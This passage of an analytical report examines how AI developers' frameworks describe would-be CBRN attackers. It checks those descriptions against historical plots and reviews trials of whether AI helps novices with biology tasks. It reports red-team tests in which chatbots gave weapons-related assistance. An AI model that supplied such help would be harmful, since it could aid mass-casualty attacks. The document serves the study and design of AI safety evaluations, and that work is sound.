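| Anthropic, 3.4 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Sufaat, probably the Rajneeshees, perhaps Aum | Cologne, Rauf, Ivins | "basic" |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | "well-resourced team", with examples | None in full | All, though Aum had the money | "top-tier" |
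| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice" with "a basic relevant technical background" | Sufaat, probably the Rajneeshees | Cologne, Rauf, Ivins | "basic", "relevant" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "an expert" | Ivins, probably Rauf | Cologne, the Rajneeshees | "expert" |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cologne, probably the Rajneeshees | Aum | "low", "medium" |
| Meta, 2.0 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Cologne, the Rajneeshees' laboratory team | Ivins, Aum as a whole | "moderate" |
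| Meta, 2.0 | "A group with extensive resources" | Aum, al-Qaeda by its income | Cologne, Ivins | "extensive" |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their least skilled attacker in almost the same way, and Sufaat fits the description exactly. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. The Cologne plotter had no known training, so he falls below both companies' descriptions, as do many of the lone attackers in Binder's records. The companies have a reason to start higher, since Anthropic's first threshold concerns weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and a home-made batch of ricin hardly has that potential. None of the six columns contains a catastrophe by that standard, so the cases are a check on how the companies describe attackers but not on how likely the feared harm is.

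Anthropic's thresholds leave out a lone specialist who wants a known weapon. The first covers people with basic backgrounds, and the second covers a team that wants something new. If Ivins sent the letters, he fits neither. He is closer to the expert such a team lacks, whom Anthropic describes as one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists that AI could replace. The omission is defensible because an expert needs the least help with the science. But Zhang's example of a radicalised microbiologist suggests that such a person might gain from help with planning, which a test built around novices would miss.

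The description of the second threshold has also improved. Evaluators could not check whether an attacker was "moderately resourced", particularly once Anthropic had used the term for both states and teams. The July version adds a footnote with an example of a well-resourced team: a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. It also sets the baseline, which many tests leave open, as a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. "Millions" is still a wide range, but an evaluator could use the example to decide whether a team qualifies.

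None of the cases matches Anthropic's description of a team with both doctorates and millions in funding. Aum had the millions but not the doctorates, and al-Qaeda had one person with a doctorate, whom it gave too little money to keep travelling. Anthropic says it wants to focus on teams that would be realistic for real attackers. The lack of a match is only weak evidence against its description, because the threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, and an attacker capable of that might not resemble anyone in the record. Still, evidence that such a team is realistic has to come from somewhere other than these cases.

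Words such as "low", "medium" and "modest" cause more trouble because they can apply to different things. Anthropic has described the attackers its current safeguards are designed against as having "relatively modest resources and expertise". Al-Qaeda's anthrax project had modest resources, but al-Qaeda as a whole had more. Two evaluators could both follow Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's wording faithfully and still disagree about whether it includes al-Qaeda, the best-known terrorist organisation of the time.

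Meta's descriptions fit the cases best because some of them specify resources without assuming skill. "A group with extensive resources", for example, describes Aum without implying that it had good scientists. Meta also says it considers an attacker's costs and access to restricted materials and laboratories, but the descriptions Zhang quotes give no figures for any of these. OpenAI also uses two much broader labels. "Non-state actors" covers every column in the table, so it does not rule out any test design. "Terrorists" would exclude the Dallas hospital technician, and arguably Ivins, if his aim was to save a vaccine programme.

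OpenAI says it wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", meaning the most that attackers could be expected to get out of a model. That amount depends on who the attackers are, how long they have and what they can spend, so a vague description of the attackers makes the standard vague too.

Tiers can be defined more precisely by stating an attacker's skill, time and budget. In 2024 Magic, a smaller AI company, described a cyberattacker with three months, $1 million of computing power and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. RAND, a research organisation, has five levels for people who might steal an AI model. The second includes a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

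Google DeepMind argues that the attackers who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be a serious threat to steal its models at the third level of RAND's scale, which includes insiders. The argument is plausible for most people with little money, but the official account of the letters describes a man who spent almost nothing and had the access he needed. An Army laboratory isn't an AI company, but the case still shows that a small budget is poor evidence that someone lacks inside access.

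### One vague tier rewritten

Google DeepMind's category of "low to medium resourced actors" can be made specific enough for an evaluator to test. It is too broad for a single profile, since it could include a man working alone in a flat, an insider and a small team backed by an organisation. The profile below covers only the small team. It draws on the Rajneeshees, al-Qaeda's scientists and both of Aum's programmes, but leaves out Aum's sarin factory, which fits a much richer attacker.

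| Feature | Range in the cases | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| People doing technical work | 1 to at least 6 | Teams of about four instead of individuals |
| Skill | Laboratory technician to doctorate, often in the wrong field or without practical work | One trained member, chosen from a neighbouring field; the others untrained |
| Facilities | A small laboratory under the group's control | A modest laboratory, with a list of everything the testers provided |
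| Money for the project | A few thousand dollars upwards, with no reliable upper limit | Two budgets, such as $5,000 and $500,000 |
| Time | 3 months to 5 years | At least three months, with repeated attempts |

Matching a trial to this profile would require considerable changes. It would have to run longer, because the eight weeks that Hong and colleagues allowed are shorter than the quickest case, and three of the four cases took more than a year. Secret groups have tended to take the nearest qualified person they trusted, so a team with one trained member from a related field is a better match than four novices or four specialists. The task would have to be a harmless substitute, as in any responsible trial.

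The table includes different budgets because the cases provide a low figure for past spending but no reliable high one. The evaluator should therefore test whether the result changes with the budget. If teams with $5,000 do as well as teams with $500,000, the uncertainty about past spending hardly matters. If they do much worse, the word "medium" in the original description was too vague, because it didn't distinguish between budgets that lead to very different results.

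No evaluator can run a five-year trial, but some of Zhang's suggestions would help. Testers can give participants the answers to steps that the assumed attacker could already manage, so that the trial starts closer to the point where AI might make a difference. They can also spread the work over several sessions, divide it among a team and allow time for people to get used to the setting. Teams that fail should be able to try again. Aum's record suggests also measuring whether a team can tell that its product is wrong. Endo's group could not, and a trial that counted only successes would not show whether AI had helped a team recognize such a failure.

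Testing realistic teams would take many more participants than testing individuals. The 153 people in the trial by Hong and colleagues would make only 30 teams of five. If six of 15 teams with AI succeeded, compared with one of 15 without it, the effect would be very large but would fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test). Evaluators could keep large trials of individuals for the early steps and study a few teams closely for the rest, though the teams would provide observations rather than a reliable success rate.

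The ranges are fragile because they come from only four teams, two of which belonged to the same sect. The upper limit on time comes from Aum's biologists alone, and leaving them out would cut it from five years to two and a half. The profile is still better than "low to medium resourced" because readers can see these weaknesses and dispute the ranges.

### Simple tiers or separate attributes

There is a good case for keeping a short ladder like Righetti's. Zhang's scales allow 12,500 combinations of levels, and no company will test more than a handful. If each evaluator picks different ones, their results will be no easier to compare than they are now. A company also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a single named tier makes that decision easier to state in public and harder to fudge.

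Another practical advantage of Righetti's approach is that the number of people in each tier can be estimated. His risk model starts with the number of potential attackers. He estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment, compared with 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. He could make these estimates because governments and universities publish figures on degrees and wealth, whereas nobody publishes figures on how many people have level 3 infrastructure and a six-month time horizon. Righetti accepts that education is only one way of sorting people, and mentions wealth and readiness to act as alternatives.

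A simple tier also depends less on a few unusual cases. Evaluators who built their profiles from the table at the start of this section would be preparing for a sect, a commune and a vaccine researcher. The next attacker may resemble none of them but could still fit a broad tier.

Zhang's main reply is that evaluators already make all these assumptions but don't write them down. His scheme requires them to fill in six boxes, so that an empty one is obvious, but they don't have to agree about which attacker matters most. He compares the present situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social records. A study of six rating agencies found that their scores agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, and that differences in which attributes they measured accounted for 38 percent of the disagreement.

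That comparison only partly supports a shared list, because the other 62 percent came from something else that a shared list would not remove. Zhang himself checked his scheme against published criteria for a good classification, but he reports no trial in which several evaluators placed the same attacker independently. The Rajneeshees fall on two boundaries at once, which suggests that evaluators would not always agree. A few evaluators could test this by placing all the cases here in an afternoon and comparing their answers.

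Judging by these cases, the objection to single tiers is stronger for designing tests than for counting potential attackers. A test needs specific participants, a room and an end date, and the label "somewhat capable group" doesn't specify any of these. A rough category is good enough for a national risk estimate as long as its errors aren't all overestimates or all underestimates. Companies could therefore keep a few simple tiers in their frameworks and attach a full attacker profile to each test. Zhang proposes something similar but more demanding. He wants companies to describe all six attributes in their frameworks and again in the report on each new model, with an outside body to check both and keep a public register.

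## Whether cases from before AI describe today's attackers

The most recent attacker in the comparison is the Cologne plotter, whom police arrested in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Evaluators who build a profile from these cases assume that what stopped attackers in 1984 or 2001 would still stop attackers today. Some specialists think this is broadly true, while others think biology has become so much easier that the old failures are misleading.

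### Why the old obstacles may remain

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that money and published science aren't enough to make a biological weapon. In her account, well-funded programmes have failed because of problems with practical skill, organisation and secrecy. Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders valued loyalty above competence, fits this account well.

In CTC Sentinel, Bergen adds the example of the Islamic State, which made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017 and loaded it into bombs and rockets. The group had about 30,000 fighters and at one point could tax more people than live in New York City, yet its gas was less concentrated than what armies used in the First World War. The group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the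 explosions, not the chlorine, were killing people.

The Islamic State ruled its own territory, so it had much less need than Aum to hide from the police. Secrecy therefore can't explain its weak results, although fighting a war may have contributed to them.

Most terrorists never run into these problems because they choose other weapons. Bergen cites a 2026 argument by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin that terrorists usually prefer accessible, reliable technology. He points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That is about ten times as many as Ivins allegedly killed with anthrax after working with it for two decades. In New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, a man killed 14 people with a truck.

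This preference helps explain why CBRN plots are rare, but it is weaker evidence about the few people who try anyway. It could also change, because someone who picks a gun for its dependability might choose differently if AI made a chemical weapon more dependable. Bergen quotes the scholars Byman and Subrahmanian, who think terrorists seldom pioneer a technology but are "often capable adopters" of it.

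### Why the obstacles may have weakened

Bergen accepts that the barriers used to be high, but he expects terrorists to be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. One of his reasons is that many terrorists are well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of the university attendees had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. He also cites an August 2026 announcement by Stanford scientists that they had used AI to design 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens, and had then made them.

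Neither of Bergen's reasons gives his argument much support. There were educated terrorists before AI, including al-Qaeda's Rauf, who had a doctorate in a directly relevant subject. A team of professional scientists made the Stanford viruses, and Bergen himself says that such work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated designs for thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Audrey Kurth Cronin objected at the time that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would be stable.

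Bergen's last reason is that the warnings now come from the leaders of AI companies, whereas politicians led the false alarm about Iraq's weapons. The AI leaders know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists, and a reputation for powerful products may be good for their business.

A better argument for treating the older cases as out of date is that ordinary laboratory biology has become cheaper and more widely understood. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, hobbyists can buy basic toolkits online for a few hundred dollars, and scientific information that was once hard to find is now easy to get. In 1993 Aum's chemist had to go to his old university's library for information. These changes began before chatbots, so the older cases would be out of date even if chatbots had never been invented.

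The same article quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, who says that producing a virus "is not as simple as" putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. An experimenter also has to work out why an attempt failed.

### How much of the skill is really tacit

Imperiale's point is about tacit knowledge, the main thing the two sides disagree about. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term for several different things and so treat many smaller barriers as one large one. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks and develops tests of AI models.

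Tacit knowledge can be divided into three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill learned through practice. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. An AI system could plausibly supply much of the weak kind. It can describe a movement, but the person still has to practise it, and it can't give a group of strangers the experience of having worked together.

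Jia and colleagues also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

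There is good evidence that people can learn the basic skills quickly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55 percent of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells growing, which the team had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The claim that basic skills are enough to make a dangerous weapon is much harder to assess, because nobody should publish the details that would prove it.

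Aum's biological programme is a useful test of this ranking. Endo's group had years of practice but still couldn't tell which stage had gone wrong, and finding the faulty stage is close to the hardest skill on the list. The case therefore supports the sceptics about expert judgement, but offers little support for their idea that a beginner's lack of manual skill is the main safeguard.

### Novices in the laboratory

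The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best direct evidence on whether AI advice makes up for missing skill. Its core sequence was three tasks that use harmless materials to model how a laboratory produces a virus. Participants with AI were no more likely to complete all three than those with only the internet (5.2 against 6.6 percent).

The trial's result differed from expectations. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, while a separate panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

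The result is still informative about large effects. By Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two proportions, the 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The top of that range is below the 10-point alarm line proposed by Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial. The comparison is rough because his line is for science graduates and a harder task, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices like these a gain that large.

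AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The team also divided the main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so the estimate is only suggestive.

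Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to find the models less helpful, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than from text.

The team supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain either. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which favoured the AI group and could make AI look more dangerous than it is. But participants could use the models only during their sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, which could make AI look less dangerous than it is.

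### Novices at a desk

Tests on a computer have given very different results. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the six-attribute scheme.)

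Average accuracy rose from about 5 percent for novices with only the internet to a little over 17 percent for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times. This is a large gain, though the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that number appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval given for it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

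On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts without it scored 22 percent. The comparison may be a little unfair to the experts, who had at most 30 minutes per question. The models did better without a human, and the Hindustan Times reports that the latest ones score between 55 and 61 percent by themselves. The novices therefore missed much of what the models could offer.

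AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where people scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the step where AI helps most, finding the right source. If they are right, AI would help someone like Rauf, who already knew the literature, less than it would help someone like the Cologne plotter. The result is less reliable than the others, however, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

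The two studies can be reconciled if AI helps with thinking but laboratory work depends on manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, draws roughly this conclusion. But a later analysis of the laboratory trial suggests that the models were also bad at some of the thinking.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the three core tasks. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a stock list, which is a desk exercise. The original analysis credited 56 people with choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several candidates and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical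 part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

The higher figure probably overstates how well the average novice would do, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the lab. Even among them, 17 of 29 failed. Still, the analysis weakens the claim that the trial proved the importance of tacit knowledge, because bad advice had ruined many attempts before manual skill could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They tested only the models, so nobody knows how much better a novice in a laboratory would now do.

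No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. A member of the trial's team recommends new trials about every six months, along with pilot studies with experts, in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by GovAI and also by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. According to the note, researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them.

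### What advice could change at each stage

Both studies test mainly knowledge and production, but real attempts also failed because of problems with material, delivery, secrecy and organisation. For each stage, the table lists what advice might change and what it can't supply.

| Failure point | What advice might change | What advice can't supply | Evidence from trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Planning | The agent, or a job that gives access to it | None from Hong's trial, which provided the materials |
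| Production | Instructions and help with finding faults | Practice, equipment | No clear gain with mid-2025 models |
| Delivery | Planning | Testing in real conditions, willing helpers | Paper exercises only |
| Secrecy | Planning | Control over what suppliers, relatives and police notice | Paper exercises at most |
| Organisation | The need for some specialists | Trust, sound judgement by leaders | None; participants worked alone |

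Advice seems most likely to matter in production. A competent outside adviser might have told Aum's biologists that their releases could not work. But the adviser would have needed accurate reports, and a novice who can't recognise a fault may not be able to describe it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A trained attacker is more likely to notice such errors and so could gain more from the same model than a novice.

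At the material stage, advice would do less, because access decided the outcome for Rauf, the Rajneeshees and the Dallas technician alike.

AI's effect on organisation is less obvious. An AI adviser could put a group like al-Qaeda at less of a disadvantage when it chooses loyalty over expertise. A group that recruits fewer specialists also has fewer people who might inform on it. But an AI system can't make leaders listen. Aum's Murai ignored warnings from his own subordinates, and he could have ignored a chatbot's as well.

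AI could make plots either harder or easier to keep secret. Zhang, in his paper on attacker profiles, notes that a company can monitor how people use a model that runs on its own computers, but not one it has published for anyone to download. A plotter who consults a hosted chatbot may therefore leave a new kind of evidence, while one who runs a downloaded model privately may leave less than the Cologne plotter did with his online advisers. Zhang cites an estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so safeguards on hosted models can delay misuse only for a limited time.

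Risk estimates depend heavily on how these stages combine. Righetti models a future AI system that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning. He estimates that it would raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1 percent to 11 percent, and the share of doctoral biologists who could from 20 percent to 40 percent. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. Multiplying out his figures shows that most of this increase comes from people without doctorates, who have been the least successful group in the past.

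His table keeps each group's rate of being caught or stopped by authorities unchanged, even though the imagined system also helps people avoid detection. This assumption matters a great deal, and none of the trials tested it.

Other forecasters expect the remaining obstacles to offset much of the gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed a fivefold gain from AI. This isn't directly comparable with Righetti's estimate, because human-caused outbreaks can include laboratory accidents, and a doubling of the total could mean a much larger rise in deliberate attacks.

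### What terrorists are known to have done with AI

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted for a study published in July 2026. As Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel, she found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had trained its fighters in person. None of this involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

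The interviews are evidence that a terrorist group has used AI for more than propaganda. They can't show how common this is, because former members who agree to talk are not a random sample. They also don't show how much AI improved the explosives, which Boko Haram's members might have built anyway. The in-person training is the most relevant detail for this dispute. If people need a teacher to learn to use AI, personal contact still matters, but a group can overcome a lack of technical skill by sending a teacher.

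Other widely reported evidence comes from researchers' conversations with chatbots. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Bergen reports that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available and that a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that several biosecurity experts described similar conversations to the New York Times in April 2026. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask.

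The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. That is hard to reconcile with the Tech Against Terrorism result, although "publicly available" can mean anything from the first page of search results to an obscure journal. Relman's experience suggests that even if every fact is public, a model could help a novice by supplying, unprompted, facts he may not know to look for. But Relman is an expert who could judge the answers, and SFist notes that experts still think an attack would take considerable expertise.

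Some models have given worrying answers in these tests, but this is not evidence that an attacker has received such answers or managed to act on them.

There is much less evidence about actual CBRN plots. The Gujarat arrests of 2025 are the most recent ricin case that Bergen discusses, and he doesn't mention a chatbot. The accused men may still have used one, since investigators may not have checked or may be saving the evidence for trial. The charges are also unproven, so even a prosecutor's claim that the men had used a chatbot would not yet be a finding. An evaluator who records such a claim should note separately whether the plotter asked a model for help, whether it gave any, and whether the help changed what he did. The evaluator could answer the first two questions from chat logs, but the third requires a judgement about what the plotter would have managed with a search engine.

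### Which parts of a profile age fastest

An attacker's prior knowledge is probably the part of an old profile that goes out of date soonest. Zhang's scale of prior knowledge still describes past attackers fairly well. But AI improved novices' answers in desk-based tests so much that an evaluator can no longer assume someone at the bottom of the scale will plan as badly as his predecessors did. What the profile says about practical knowledge should stay accurate for longer, at least until a new laboratory trial finds otherwise.

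Cases from before AI models existed contain no evidence of how well attackers can use them, and that skill changes with every new product. The novices in both studies got less out of the models than they could have. As people get used to AI, evaluations that rely on unpractised users will understate what ordinary attackers can do.

Evidence about how long past attempts took is also likely to become outdated quickly. Faster progress on single tasks with AI doesn't yet amount to a faster attack, but it is reason to doubt that an attack today would take at least as long as an old project did. This matters most for people who give up early, since shorter tasks need less patience. AI would do less to shorten the months a plotter spends waiting for a delivery or looking for a source.

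Staff numbers from old cases may be only partly outdated. AI may replace an adviser, like the one who coached the Cologne plotter over Telegram, sooner than it replaces the eight people who visited restaurants for the Rajneeshees. Before lowering the headcount in an old case, an evaluator should therefore check what each member did.

Changes in attackers' money and facilities are harder to judge. Cheaper equipment lowers the cost of basic work, but few budgets survive from the old cases, so there is little to update. Evidence about access to restricted material or a specialised laboratory should go out of date most slowly, because that access depends on employers, suppliers and laws. The situation can still change abruptly if a supplier relaxes its checks or a new technique makes the restricted material unnecessary.

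For each baseline taken from an old case, evaluators could record the year and the help available at the time. They could then retest the parts that depend on information when a new model comes out, and retest the parts that depend on access only when the rules or the technology change.
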